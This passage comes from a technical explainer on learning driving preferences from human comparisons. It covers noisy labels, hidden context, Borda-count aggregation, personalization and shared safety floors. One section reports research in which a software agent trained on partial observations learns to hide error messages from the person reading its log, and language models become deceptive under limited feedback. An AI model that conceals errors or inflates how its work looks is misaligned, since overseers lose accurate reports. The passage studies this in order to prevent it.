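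Mistakes in safety labels can loosen a cost limit in the same way. Suppose a policy makes nine safe runs with a cost of −0.41 each and one unsafe run with a cost of 4.60. The average cost is 0.09, which exceeds the limit of zero, so the policy fails. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the fitted costs become −0.32 and 2.11, the average falls to −0.08, and the policy passes. Li and colleagues' proposed dead zone would raise the unsafe run's cost again. But it assumes that labels are correct, so it would also raise the cost of any safe run mistakenly labelled unsafe.

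### Why bias doesn't average out

Slips can be corrected because most answers are still right, but that may not hold if a van hides the pedestrian in every clip of a certain crossing. Suppose the passenger would strongly prefer the slower car if she saw the pedestrian, but picks the faster one 70% of the time because the van blocks her view.

The model then estimates that the faster car is better by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. After ten answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 2.2, so the slower car might still be better. After a thousand answers, it runs from 0.7 to 1.0. The interval no longer includes values that favor the slower car, but the estimate is still wrong.

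By then, a program that asks about the cases it is most uncertain about would have stopped asking about this crossing. A test on held-back answers would not reveal the problem either, because those answers contain the same mistake.

### Simulated imperfect teachers

Researchers can measure the effect of errors precisely only if they know the right answers, so they often replace people with scripts. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a set of such scripts, which they call teachers. Each compares clips by their true reward but can have one flaw:

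- The stochastic teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model with β at 1.
- The mistaken teacher picks the right clip and then flips 10% of its answers.
- The myopic teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip, multiplying the reward by 0.9 for each step further back.
- The equal teacher answers "equal" when the two totals are close.
- The skipping teacher refuses to answer when neither clip shows enough of the desired behaviour.

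Myopia is a bias rather than noise. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight, and the first step carries less than 1% as much weight as the last, so a near miss at the start would hardly count.

Lee and colleagues tested two preference-based learning methods on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs for each combination. They compared each trained policy with one that had learned from the true reward. Both methods did fairly well when the answers were correct, even if some were "equal" or missing, but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers, which can give wrong answers.

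In theory, a flip rate of 10% should leave rankings intact, but that result assumes unlimited answers, and the walking tasks allowed at most 2,000. A large neural network can memorize 200 wrong answers by adjusting its reward to fit them. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that networks tend to learn general patterns first and fit the noise afterwards, so the damage may grow as training continues.

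On the four-legged walking robot, the equal and skipping teachers produced better policies than the teacher that always picked a winner. When two clips are nearly identical, picking the one with the higher true reward is correct, but it makes the model treat a trivial difference as a real preference.

These experiments cover only some of the causes in the first table. None of the teachers misses a hazard or misjudges a rare event, and each has only one flaw at a time, whereas a tired person might be both careless and forgetful. The scores measure how well the robot did its task, not how much harm it caused. They show that modest error rates can spoil a policy, but they don't show how often real passengers make mistakes.

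### Hazards the person cannot see

A car's sensors may detect a pedestrian whom the person judging the clip can't see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this situation mathematically. They assume that a person who sees only an observation *o* forms a belief *B*(τ | *o*) about which trajectory τ really took place, and then judges the clip by its average utility under that belief:

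$$u_{\text{seen}}(o)=\sum_{\tau}B(\tau\mid o)\,u(\tau).$$

Suppose a clip shows a car passing a parked van without slowing. Driving on is worth 1 point if nobody is behind the van and −20 if somebody is, while slowing down is worth 0. The person judging the clip thinks there is a 2% chance that somebody is there. For her, the expected value of driving on is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.58, so she prefers this clip to one in which the car slows down.

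Standard preference learning assigns the same utility, 0.58, to every trajectory that looks like this, including those in which the car has detected a pedestrian behind the van. Training a policy on these utilities therefore doesn't reward it for slowing down for her. Lang and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons, and observations that depend only on what happened, the method selects whatever policy looks best to the person.

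They distinguish two ways such a policy can go wrong. In *deceptive inflation*, it looks better than the truly best policy, and people overestimate it more. In *overjustification*, it corrects people's underestimates but does worse overall. Under the same conditions, a policy that appears best but isn't must show at least one of these faults when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't appear best. "Deceptive" here describes the effect on people's beliefs and doesn't require intention.

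Their examples involve a software agent that installs programs while a person reads only the log. The agent can run a command and hide its error messages. If the person isn't suspicious enough of a log without errors, training rewards the agent for hiding them. In another example, the agent can print a long report to prove that an installation worked, although the person would rather not read it. If she is too suspicious of a short log, training rewards the long report. A car could similarly learn to brake harder than necessary so that passengers notice it has detected a pedestrian.

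These examples are deliberately tiny, but the problem also occurs in practice. Lang and colleagues mention an earlier case in which people misread the movements of a simulated robot hand. They also cite experiments by others in which language models became deceptive after training on feedback from people who had limited time or information.

### Correcting for a partial view

If engineers knew what people believed when they watched a clip, they could include that belief in the model and estimate people's true utilities from their answers. Lang and colleagues tested this on four versions of the software examples, using a simulated person whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard preference learning never found the best policy, while the method that modeled beliefs found it in three of the four versions. The researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback in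 that version did not determine the utilities.

In the van example, suppose the person's answers show that the clip is worth 0.58 to her, and the engineer knows she believes there is a 2% chance of a hidden pedestrian. Her answers fit values of 1 for an empty road and −20 for a hidden pedestrian, but they also fit 0.59 and 0, which would mean that driving at a pedestrian does no harm. The engineer can't tell which pair is right from more clips with the same van, but could from a clip of the same crossing filmed from above, because the person would see the pedestrian and judge that outcome directly.

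Lang and colleagues prove that when the answers determine the utilities, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result. They admit that these beliefs are hard to specify, because beliefs differ between people and nobody forms a belief about everything in a scene.

Showing people more may therefore be easier than modelling what they think they saw. An engineer could add the car's own detections to the clip, or replay it from several angles. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few judgements based on a full view, which are harder to collect, with many based on a partial view. They also suggest letting people question the system about what happened, though engineers would then need a reliable way to get answers from it. Neither a replay nor the car's detections will show a pedestrian whom every sensor missed.

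### Misjudged risks

A person can also see everything in a clip and still misjudge what might have happened. One such error is the *illusion of control*, the tendency to overestimate one's control over chance events. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) represents it by raising each outcome's true probability to a power *n* and rescaling the results to add up to 1. When *n* is 2, a person treats a 30% chance of losing control as 16% and a 1% chance as about 1 in 9,800, so the error is proportionally far larger for rare events.

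A user who misjudges a risk can distort what a model learns about harm. Suppose stopping late saves a driver time worth 1 point but has a 1% chance of causing a skid, in which she would lose 1,000 points. That risk amounts to an average loss of 10 points, so she should stop early. But if she thinks the chance is 1 in 9,800, she expects to lose only about 0.1 points and stops late. A model that assumes she knows the true odds will infer that she would lose fewer than 100 points in a skid, when she would actually lose 1,000.

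People give some rare harms too much weight and others too little, so engineers can't correct the error by multiplying every rare harm by the same factor. Prospect theory describes overweighting, but the illusion of control makes people give too little weight to what might go wrong.

### How wrong can the model of a person be?

Since no model of human judgement is perfect, Hong and colleagues asked whether a small error in the model always causes a small error in the learned reward. They studied learning from demonstrations rather than comparisons, but both methods depend on a model of how people choose.

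Their first result is negative. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as braking forces, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the assumed model predicts but whose true reward is very different from the inferred one. This person departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data. For example, she might like braking at exactly 3.017 m/s² but not at 3.016 or 3.018. The researchers consider this case unlikely in practice.

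Their second result rules out such people by assuming that choices respond smoothly to the reward. If raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. The average error then has a limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\hat\theta-\theta\rVert^2\big]\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\,D.$$

Here θ denotes the true reward parameters and θ̂ the inferred ones. *D* is the average mismatch between the person's actual choices and the model's predictions, and *c* measures how sharply the choices depend on the reward. Halving *D* halves the upper limit on the squared error.

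But the limit can be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues also bound the mismatch that results from wrong beliefs about chance. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, that bound is 100,000 times the error in the person's beliefs. An error of 0.01 would give a bound of 1,000, which guarantees practically nothing. The smoothness assumption can also fail, as they show with a simple navigation example.

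Their experimental results are more encouraging than the formula. In three grid worlds, a simulated person could walk past lava to a distant goal or settle for a nearer, smaller reward, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The more she underestimated this risk, the more she favoured the distant goal and the less accurate the inferred reward became. But the reward error rose less than proportionally with the mismatch.

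They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players. As they moved the assumed model of the players step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the estimate of where the players wanted to land improved.

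This supports work on better models of people, but the researchers already had data on the players' actual behaviour to guide their changes. A carmaker that knows only that its model is wrong doesn't know which way to change it. *Human irrationality* (2021) suggests that the standard assumption, that people choose by the usual noisy rule, can be a harmful default. In randomly generated tasks and a simulated car environment, wrongly assuming this did far more harm than the irrationality itself did when the program modelled its type correctly.

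*Human irrationality* gives the example of a person who looks only a few steps ahead and takes a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed a larger one further away. A program that assumes she saw both will infer that she values the small reward almost as much as the large one.

Lang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it is impossible to learn both people's flaws and their values from the same data without further assumptions. For example, a driver who stops late may not mind near misses, or she may think they never happen, and her driving looks the same in both cases. An engineer could find out which is true by asking her how often she thinks a late stop leads to a near miss.

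### Fitting a model that expects slips

Slips are easier to handle because engineers can include them in the likelihood. Instead of fitting the Bradley–Terry probability directly, the engineer fits

$$\tilde P(A\succ B)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma\big(u(A)-u(B)\big)+\varepsilon.$$

If the flip rate is 10% and the passenger picks A in 89.2% of her answers, the best fit is again a gap of 4.60. The correction also makes surprising answers less influential. If the model already has a gap of 4.60 and she picks B, the ordinary loss narrows the gap by 0.99 times the step size. Including the flip rate reduces this to 0.07 times the step size, because her answer is more likely to be a slip than a real preference for B.

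The method assumes that everyone slips equally often on every question and that the engineer knows how often. If people slip more as they tire, the engineer could let ε rise with the number of questions already answered. The size of the largest gaps would still be very uncertain. If the passenger picks A in 88 of 100 answers, the corrected gap is 3.66, but if she picks it in 90, the gap is infinite. Because two answers in a hundred can make a serious hazard look infinitely bad, engineers still need a penalty on extreme utilities, and preferably a separate estimate of harm.

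*Label smoothing* looks similar but has a different effect. Lee and colleagues, following Christiano and colleagues, replaced each answer *y* with 0.9*y* + 0.05, so that a definite choice counted as 95% instead of 100%. This prevents the network from widening a utility gap without limit to fit a single answer, but it also shrinks the gaps further. If slips have already reduced a gap from 4.60 to 2.11, smoothing reduces it to 1.76. Lee and colleagues tested smoothing on a walking robot with 500 answers from the mistaken teacher and found only marginal gains.

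### Finding out how reliable a person is

Some people answer more carefully than others, and engineers can allow for this by estimating a separate β for each person. For example, if two passengers have the same utilities and A is better than B by 2, the passenger with a β of 1 picks A 88% of the time and the one with a β of 0.5 picks it 73% of the time. The model then gives the first passenger's answers more weight. This works only if their utilities are the same, because answers alone can't separate β from the scale of the utilities.

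Lowering β also can't reproduce the effect of slips. It shrinks every gap by the same factor, while a flip rate of 10% reduces a gap of 0.41 to 80% of its true size and one of 4.60 to 46%. Someone who is careful but sometimes hits the wrong key would therefore look quite reliable on close questions and surprisingly unreliable on obvious ones. An engineer needs both close and obvious questions to tell slips from a low β.

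Asking a question twice shows how consistent a person is. Karagulle and colleagues did this with their whole set of stop-sign questions, and all the models they tested predicted the less consistent participants less well. If a person picks A with probability *q* each time, her two answers agree with probability

$$q^2+(1-q)^2.$$

Suppose a user answers the same question twice. If the question has an obvious answer and she gives the wrong one by mistake 10% of the time (her flip rate), her two answers will match 82% of the time. If the question is close, so that she chooses one option with a probability *p* of 0.60, they will match only 52% of the time, even if she makes no mistakes. A low match rate may therefore mean that she is careless or that the questions were close. A few questions with an obvious answer, such as a choice between stopping and hitting a pedestrian, give a better estimate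 of the flip rate.

Repetition can also correct slips. If someone answers an obvious question three times and the engineer takes the majority, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, assuming the slips are independent. That requires some time between repeats so that the person doesn't remember her last answer. Repetition also triples the number of questions, and it doesn't help with a hidden pedestrian or a misjudged risk, because the person would give the same wrong answer each time.

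### "Equal" is not "cannot tell"

With an "equal" option, people don't have to choose between near ties, and the experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest that this can improve learning. An "equal" answer also moves the model's two utility estimates closer together, which is right if the passenger has watched both stops and doesn't mind which she gets.

If a van blocked her view, however, the same answer would teach the model that the two clips are equally safe. She needs a separate "cannot tell" option that leaves the pair out of training. The engineer should also keep a record of those pairs, because they show where people need a better view. Both options work only if participants use them honestly, and a bored participant may choose either one to finish faster.

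Questions that receive "equal" answers are not necessarily wasted. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues found that selecting the pairs for which the model's predictions were least certain led to more "equal" answers than other methods did, but still produced better policies.

### Filtering out suspect answers

*RIME* goes further and removes answers that look wrong. Its program compares each answer with the current model's prediction and calculates the loss, −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to that answer. The program then sorts the answers in three ways:

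1. It keeps an answer if the loss is below a lower threshold.
2. It reverses an answer if the loss is above a much higher threshold.
3. It leaves out everything in between.

The lower threshold comes from a simple argument. If correct answers never have a loss above ρ, the model gives each of them a probability of at least *e*<sup>−ρ</sup>. A flipped answer then has a probability of at most 1 − *e*<sup>−ρ</sup>, so its loss is at least

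$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho})\ \approx\ -\ln\rho+\frac{\rho}{2}.$$

With ρ at 0.2, the loss threshold is 1.71, so the program flags as suspect any answer to which the model gave less than an 18% chance. Cheng and colleagues set ρ to the highest loss among the answers the program accepted in the previous round. They add an allowance that is larger early in training, when the policy keeps producing unfamiliar behaviour and the model may give correct answers a low probability.

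Because the reward model is used to filter the answers it learns from, its early errors can reinforce themselves. Cheng and colleagues therefore train it before any person answers a question, using a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. This step provides no information about what people want, but they report that it makes later filtering more reliable than starting the model from random values. They also report that RIME clearly outperformed earlier methods on six simulated robot tasks with noisy answers.

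The test suited the filter because a script always picked the clip with the higher true reward, then flipped answers at a fixed rate. Near ties between clips would break the assumption behind the threshold. A passenger who prefers A only 60% of the time will honestly pick B the other 40%, and those answers have a loss of 0.92 even under a perfect model. Setting ρ at 0.92 to include them reduces the lower bound on the loss of flipped answers to 0.51, so the two ranges overlap and the filter can't separate honest answers from mistaken ones.

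### When the surprising answer is right

This kind of filter treats surprising answers as likely errors, but a correct warning about a rare hazard is also surprising. Suppose a model has learned from hundreds of ordinary streets that passengers dislike needless slowing. In one clip, a ball rolls out between two parked cars. A passenger prefers the car that slows to a crawl because she expects a child to follow. If the model gave her answer a probability of 0.5%, its loss is 5.3. That exceeds an upper threshold of 4.6, so the program would reverse her answer and train the car to keep going.

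Average accuracy would hide the loss of these correct warnings. Suppose 1,000 answers include 100 mistakes and ten such warnings, and all 110 strongly contradict the model. A filter that reverses all 110 corrects the mistakes but loses every warning, and the share of correct answers still rises from 90% to 99%. Including a flip rate in the likelihood reduces the influence of surprising answers rather than reversing them, but it also weakens the warnings.

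It would be safer to repeat the questions that got surprising answers. With a flip rate of 10%, about ten of the 100 slips would recur, and about nine of the ten warnings would be repeated. This would take 110 extra questions and leave the engineer about 19 answers to examine by hand, about half of them real warnings. Showing the passenger the clip again, perhaps from another angle, would also let her say what she had noticed.

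## Users who disagree, and users who change their minds

A surprising answer can also come from a passenger who wants something different. Suppose 60 of 100 passengers always prefer the early stop A and the other 40 always prefer the late stop B. A single preference model fitted to all their answers gives A a 60% chance of being chosen and a utility ln(60/40), or 0.41, higher than B's. It would give the same numbers for one passenger who slightly prefers A and picks it 60% of the time.

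An engineer could distinguish a hundred passengers with firm but conflicting preferences from one passenger who wavers by asking each question twice. The hundred would all repeat their answers, but the wavering passenger often wouldn't. This test requires a record of who gave which answer, which pooled datasets often leave out.

### Pooled comparisons as an election

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information *hidden context*. It includes anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the model, such as who is answering, what day it is, or which criterion the researchers asked them to use.

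They prove what a Bradley–Terry model learns when it ignores hidden context. With unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, it ranks the options by their *Borda count*, a well-known voting rule. The Borda count of an option *a* is the average probability that it wins a comparison:

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}P(a\text{ beats }b).$$

Here *n* is the number of options, and an option's comparison with itself counts as one half.

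Suppose a car can stop 6 m, 3 m or 1 m short of an occupied crosswalk. Four in five passengers are in a hurry and mildly prefer to stop closer. The others strongly object to the 1 m stop as unsafe, perhaps because a car once hit them.

| Stop | Utility, hurried (80%) | Utility, cautious (20%) | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 3 m | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.57 |
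| 1 m | 2 | −30 | −4.4 | 0.70 |

The 1 m stop wins 80% of its comparisons with each of the other stops, so its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 = 0.70, the highest of the three. But its average utility is by far the lowest, because its utility is only 1 point higher than the 3 m stop's for each hurried passenger and 31 points lower for each cautious passenger.

Changing −30 to −3,000 would leave the Borda count at 0.70, because a cautious passenger can reject the 1 m stop only once per comparison, however much she fears it. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count in effect replaces each person's utility for an option with the share of options she likes less, then averages those shares across people.

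These figures assume that people always pick the stop they prefer. If their choices vary as the Bradley–Terry model predicts (with β = 1), the hurried passengers sometimes pick the 3 m stop and the objection carries a little more weight. The 1 m stop still wins, by 0.60 to 0.55.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled answers makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and badly hurts those who need the money.

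Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when users disagree, no algorithm can always recover the ranking of options by average utility from comparisons alone, however many it has. The ranking learned from comparisons does match the ranking by average utility if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every option. Average utility may not be the right goal either, since using it could let a few people with extreme views decide the outcome for everyone.

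### Choosing the clips and gaming the vote

If the cautious group grows to 40%, the 3 m stop beats the 1 m stop by 0.63 to 0.57, although 60% of passengers still prefer the 1 m stop. The 3 m stop wins because it beats the 6 m stop in every comparison. If the engineer had left the 6 m stop out of the questions, the 1 m stop would have won by 0.55 to 0.45. An engineer's choice of clips can therefore determine how close a car comes to pedestrians.

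The Borda count can also reward dishonest answers, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that preference learning inherits this weakness. Suppose the hurried 60% falsely claim to prefer the 6 m stop to the 3 m stop. The count of the 3 m stop falls from 0.63 to 0.43, and the 1 m stop wins. Few passengers would work out this strategy on their own, but an organised group might.

### Measuring how much people disagree

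Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fitting a range of utilities to each option instead of a single number. In the simplest version, each option has a mean utility μ and a spread σ:

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread warns the engineer that something missing from the data affects how people judge that option.

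They tested the idea on comparisons of chatbot answers. People had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the model was trained without labels showing which. In this model, the answers themselves explained 53% of the variation in utility, compared with 89% in a model trained only on the helpfulness data and 77% in one trained only on the harmlessness data.

The researchers then scored each answer by the bottom end of its range, so that an answer scored well only if it did well by nearly any standard. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, an ordinary preference model ranked the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. With the cautious score and a more flexible kind of range, that rate fell to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

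A carmaker could use the same kind of score to penalise a stop that a minority finds intolerable. But a wide spread doesn't show who objects or why, and careless answers can widen it too. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore recommend that designers examine the flagged options themselves.

### Working out what kind of user is in the car

A carmaker could avoid pooling by fitting a separate model to each passenger, but each would then have to answer dozens of questions. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, share most of the learning between users. They describe each user by a *latent variable* *z*, a short list of numbers that a neural network called an encoder estimates from a few of her answers. A reward model takes *z* as an extra input:

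$$P(A\succ B\mid z)=\sigma\big(r(A,z)-r(B,z)\big).$$

The same stop can then score high for a hurried passenger and low for a cautious one. Nobody has to sort the users into types or decide what the numbers mean, because training adjusts both networks until they predict each user's answers well. The engineer only has to record which answers came from the same person. A policy that also takes *z* as an input can adapt to a new passenger after a few questions.

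Poddar and colleagues tested this with simulated users who wanted a robot to go to different places or put objects in different locations. In a maze, a single Bradley–Terry model averaged the users' goals, and the resulting policy went somewhere none of them wanted. When one group was larger, the single model followed the majority. The policy with the latent variable *z* reached the right place almost as often as one that was given each user's goal. Choosing the questions that would reveal the most about *z* halved the number needed for the same performance.

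Because comparisons don't determine the scale of anyone's utilities, some users' learned rewards were far larger than others', which disrupted the training of the shared policy. Poddar and colleagues replaced each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that state to the others in the data. This is in effect a Borda count for one person, and it puts everyone on a scale from 0 to 1. It works well for putting a bowl in the right room, but it would be a poor measure of harm, because a 1 m stop and a collision would both score close to 0 if a passenger rejected them in nearly every comparison.

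The latent variable can also stop distinguishing between users without anyone noticing. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the encoder sometimes gives every user the same *z*, so the reward model treats everyone the same. Their dataset had four types of simulated user, who judged chatbot answers by qualities such as honesty or helpfulness. With the smaller of two language models, the latent-variable method predicted 57.0% of choices and a single model for all users predicted 57.1%. Poddar and colleagues had reported 61.5% for the latent-variable method and 53.5% for the single model, using the same kinds of user and an older language model.

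Kim and Kim address this by inventing an opposite for each user, with all her answers reversed, and training the encoder to give the opposite a mirror-image *z*. Together with two other changes to the networks, this raised accuracy to 61.6%. A carmaker could also test a model by reversing a passenger's answers. If her *z* doesn't change, the model isn't using her answers to tell her apart from anyone else.

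### Different goals, shared safety rules

Even passengers who want different things may agree on what is unsafe, as Lin and Brown assume. With *K* as the shared penalty for an unsafe step, their reward for each user is

$$r(s,a,z)=r_{\text{personal}}(s,a,z)-K\cdot[\text{unsafe}].$$

The bracket is 1 if the step is unsafe and 0 if it isn't. Every user prefers every safe run to every unsafe one if

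$$K>2L\,\max|r_{\text{personal}}|,$$

where *L* is the number of steps in a run.

If a run has 50 steps and each step earns a personal reward between −1 and 1, the worst case is a user who hates everything about the safe run, which earns −50, and loves everything about the unsafe run, which earns 50 before the penalty. For her to prefer the safe run, the penalty *K* for a single unsafe step must exceed 100. With *K* at 101, the unsafe run scores −51 and she prefers the safe one, but with *K* at 80 it scores −30, so she would choose the unsafe run.

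If the condition holds, no user ever chooses an unsafe run over a safe one, so even a single model fitted to unlimited pooled answers ranks every safe run above every unsafe one. An engineer might therefore hope to get safe behaviour on a new task by adding this pooled reward to the task's own reward, without asking users more questions.

However, the pooled reward also contains the users' goals. Lin and Brown prove that if one group's share of the data is large enough, the pooled ranking is exactly that group's ranking. For the three stops, their formula gives a threshold of two thirds, which is why the pooled ranking matched the hurried passengers' ranking when they supplied 80% of the data but not when they supplied 60%.

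Suppose most people who supplied the comparisons wanted a robot to move slowly, but the new task is to move fast. The engineer weights the pooled reward by ω and the new task's reward by 1 − ω.

| Behaviour | New task's reward | Pooled reward | Total, ω = 0.1 | Total, ω = 0.3 | Total, ω = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, through a hazard | 10 | −10 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Fast and safe | 8 | 0 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
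| Slow and safe | 2 | 8 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 5.0 |

With ω at 0.1, the robot drives through the hazard, and with ω at 0.5, it does the majority's old task instead of the new one. Only weights between about 0.17 and 0.43 produce the right behaviour, and an engineer who can't measure safety directly can't find that range. If the majority liked slow movement enough to give the slow run a pooled reward of 40, no weight would work.

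### Combining skills instead of rewards

Lin and Brown combine behaviours instead. They use the latent-variable method to learn a range of users' rewards from the crowd's comparisons, then train a policy to behave as each kind of user would like. Each value of *z* selects one of these behaviours, or *skills*. For a new task, a second policy chooses a skill at every step and learns only from that task's reward. It cannot choose actions directly, and a penalty discourages it from picking values of *z* unlike those in the crowd's data. If every skill avoids unsafe steps, the second policy will avoid them in whatever order it uses the skills.

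This argument works for rules about single steps but not for limits on a total. Suppose a ride may contain at most one abrupt stop. One skill brakes abruptly once, in the first half of the ride, and another does so once, in the second half, so each respects the limit. A policy that switches from the first skill to the second halfway through could produce two abrupt stops. Lin and Brown suggest making the policy keep each skill for longer, but this makes the policy less flexible.

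Two variants were tested on six simulated tasks. Safe-VPL learns a reward for each kind of user and then a policy, while Safe-CPL learns the policy from the comparisons without a reward. In the table, a task reward of 1 matches a method that knows the true safety rule, and a safety cost of 1 matches a method trained on the task reward alone.

| Method | Average task reward | Average safety cost |
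|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus pooled reward, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Safe-VPL | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Safe-CPL | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Task reward plus reward from safety-only comparisons | 1.04 | 0.01 |

On average, both variants were safer and did better at the task than adding the pooled reward. But the results varied by task. In Reach, where a robot must reach a target without entering hazardous areas, Safe-VPL had a safety cost of 0.166, compared with 0.101 for the pooled reward. In two other tasks, the pooled reward also caused no harm and earned more task reward than either variant.

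The advantage of skills was clearer when one group supplied ten times as much data as each of the others. Averaged over ten weights, the pooled reward's safety cost rose from 0.35 to 0.45 and its task reward fell from 1.07 to 0.93. The task reward of the new variants fell by at most 0.02, and their safety cost stayed at or below 0.04.

The last row of the table is a good reason to ask people about safety separately whenever possible, as Dai and colleagues did for chatbots. The skill-based method is mainly useful when the available comparisons already mix safety with everything else.

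A program generated all the preference labels in these experiments from known rewards, and no people took part. The program used a penalty of only 10 because larger penalties made it harder for the simulated robots to explore. In Reach, with clips of 16 steps and a personal reward of at most 1 per step, the theorem requires a penalty above 32. The good results therefore don't depend on the theorem's guarantee or confirm it.

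When Lin and Brown flipped labels at random, safety got worse as the share of flipped labels grew, while task reward hardly changed. This is worrying for a carmaker, because a car trained on careless answers could be less safe and still reach its destinations on time. Safety also got worse when the encoder saw only a few comparisons from each user. If both clips in those comparisons were unsafe, the model could mistake the less unsafe one for something the user wanted.

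### Picking a style directly

A carmaker can let a passenger choose her driving style instead of inferring it from her answers. In PECAN, by Nemlekar and colleagues, users click on a point in a space of driving styles. The system learns this space from demonstrations of several tasks, such as slowing for a red light and crossing an intersection. One network identifies the task in a demonstration, and another represents the demonstration's style as a point between −1 and 1 on each axis. A third reconstructs the trajectory from the task and the style.

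People label some demonstrations as similar in style so that a point in the style space means the same thing in every task. Labelled examples of the most extreme styles end up at the corners of the space, so a user can find an intermediate style by clicking between them. Participants liked the system more as they became familiar with it.

A passenger who picks her own point can't be outvoted, but she depends on the people who decided which behaviours go together. Nemlekar and colleagues give the example of a teacher who labels late braking and tailgating as the same aggressive style. Someone who wants brisk braking at red lights might then also get a car that tailgates. Driving at the aggressive corner can also be as dangerous as the demonstrations that defined it.

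### When a passenger changes her mind

One passenger's preferences can also differ between trips. Suppose she is in a hurry on 80% of her trips and cautious on the rest, perhaps because her child is in the car. The table of the three stops then applies to her just as it applies to a crowd. A model that ignores the kind of trip would choose the 1 m stop on every ride, including those with the child. Adding the reason for the difference as an input would fix this, for example by letting her tell the car that a child is on board.

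When a user changes her mind for good, the model must give her older answers less weight. Suppose she compared the 1 m and 3 m stops 40 times last year and picked the 1 m stop 30 times. After a frightening near miss, she picks the 3 m stop ten times in a row. With equal weights, the 1 m stop still leads by 30 answers to 20. If last year's answers count for a quarter as much, the 3 m stop leads by 12.5 to 7.5. But this would also give less weight to a warning she gave last year about a rare hazard, even though she still believes it.

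Answering more comparisons is tedious, and people often find it easier to say what they dislike. *User-Driven Adaptation* (2024) describes a system that chooses routes by a weighted sum of efficiency, scenery and road condition, and changes the weights when the user complains. A search program looks for new weights that stay close to the old ones, produce a route that avoids what the user complained about, and increase the weight on the relevant attribute, such as road condition after a complaint about bumps.

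Twenty participants watched videos of simulated rides on three maps, with four possible routes on each, and could complain about each recommended route. Complaints fell from 20 on the first map to 11 on the second and 2 on the third. Four participants had ranked the recommended route first on the first map, compared with 19 on the third.

The study had no comparison group whose weights stayed the same, so some of the improvement may have come from differences between the maps. The researchers also expected participants' preferences to stay constant during the study, so the results show that complaints can correct a wrong starting guess, but not how well the system follows someone whose preferences change.

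None of the attributes was safety, and complaints would be a poor guide to it. Suppose a cautious car annoys its passenger by braking early on one ride in 20, while a bolder car has a near miss on one ride in 10,000. Over 1,000 rides, the cautious car would get about 50 complaints, and the bolder car would probably get none, because its chance of a near miss would be only about 10%. A system that simply followed complaints would keep getting bolder until something went wrong. It would be safer to act on complaints about danger at once, and to let complaints about slowness change the car's behaviour only within a fixed safety limit.

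### Personal settings or one limit for everyone

With personal settings, the cautious passengers would get 3 m stops in their own cars, and the hurried passengers would keep their 1 m stops. Nobody would have a reason to answer dishonestly, because each person's answers would affect only her own ride. A mistake in one passenger's model would also affect only her car, whereas a badly chosen common limit would affect every car.

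But passengers would then also choose risks for people outside the car, which is the main argument for a shared *floor*, a minimum standard of safety that no setting can go below. That floor is hard to learn from users. Lin and Brown consider users who agree on what counts as harm but tolerate different amounts of it. Such users unanimously reject only what exceeds the most permissive user's limit. If five passengers would accept 1, 2, 2, 3 and 50 near misses per 10,000 rides, they unanimously reject only rates above 50. Adding more users can never make that limit stricter, and one reckless person can loosen it for everyone.

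Someone therefore has to set the floor deliberately. Passengers could still ask for more caution than it requires. In terms of cost limits, where lower is stricter, the car would use

$$d=\min(d_{\text{floor}},\ d_{\text{passenger}}).$$

If the safety floor allows at most 2 near misses per 10,000 rides, a passenger who would accept 50 still gets a car limited to 2, and a passenger who would accept only 1 gets a car limited to 1.

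A floor can be too strict, and some passengers will resent a limit they would not have chosen, though it usually delays them by a few seconds per crosswalk. Without a floor, a cautious passenger can make her own car stop at 3 m, but she still has to cross in front of everyone else's. If whoever sets the floor only counts votes, she will be outvoted there too, so they should also ask how strongly people object.

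## Acting on the learned model, asking the user and testing the result

A shared safety floor limits what passengers can ask for, but within that limit the car chooses its behaviour using a learned model's scores. Because those scores are estimates, a policy trained to maximise them will favour behaviours that the model scores too highly, even if the model predicts almost all of a passenger's answers correctly.

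### Why a harder search can make things worse

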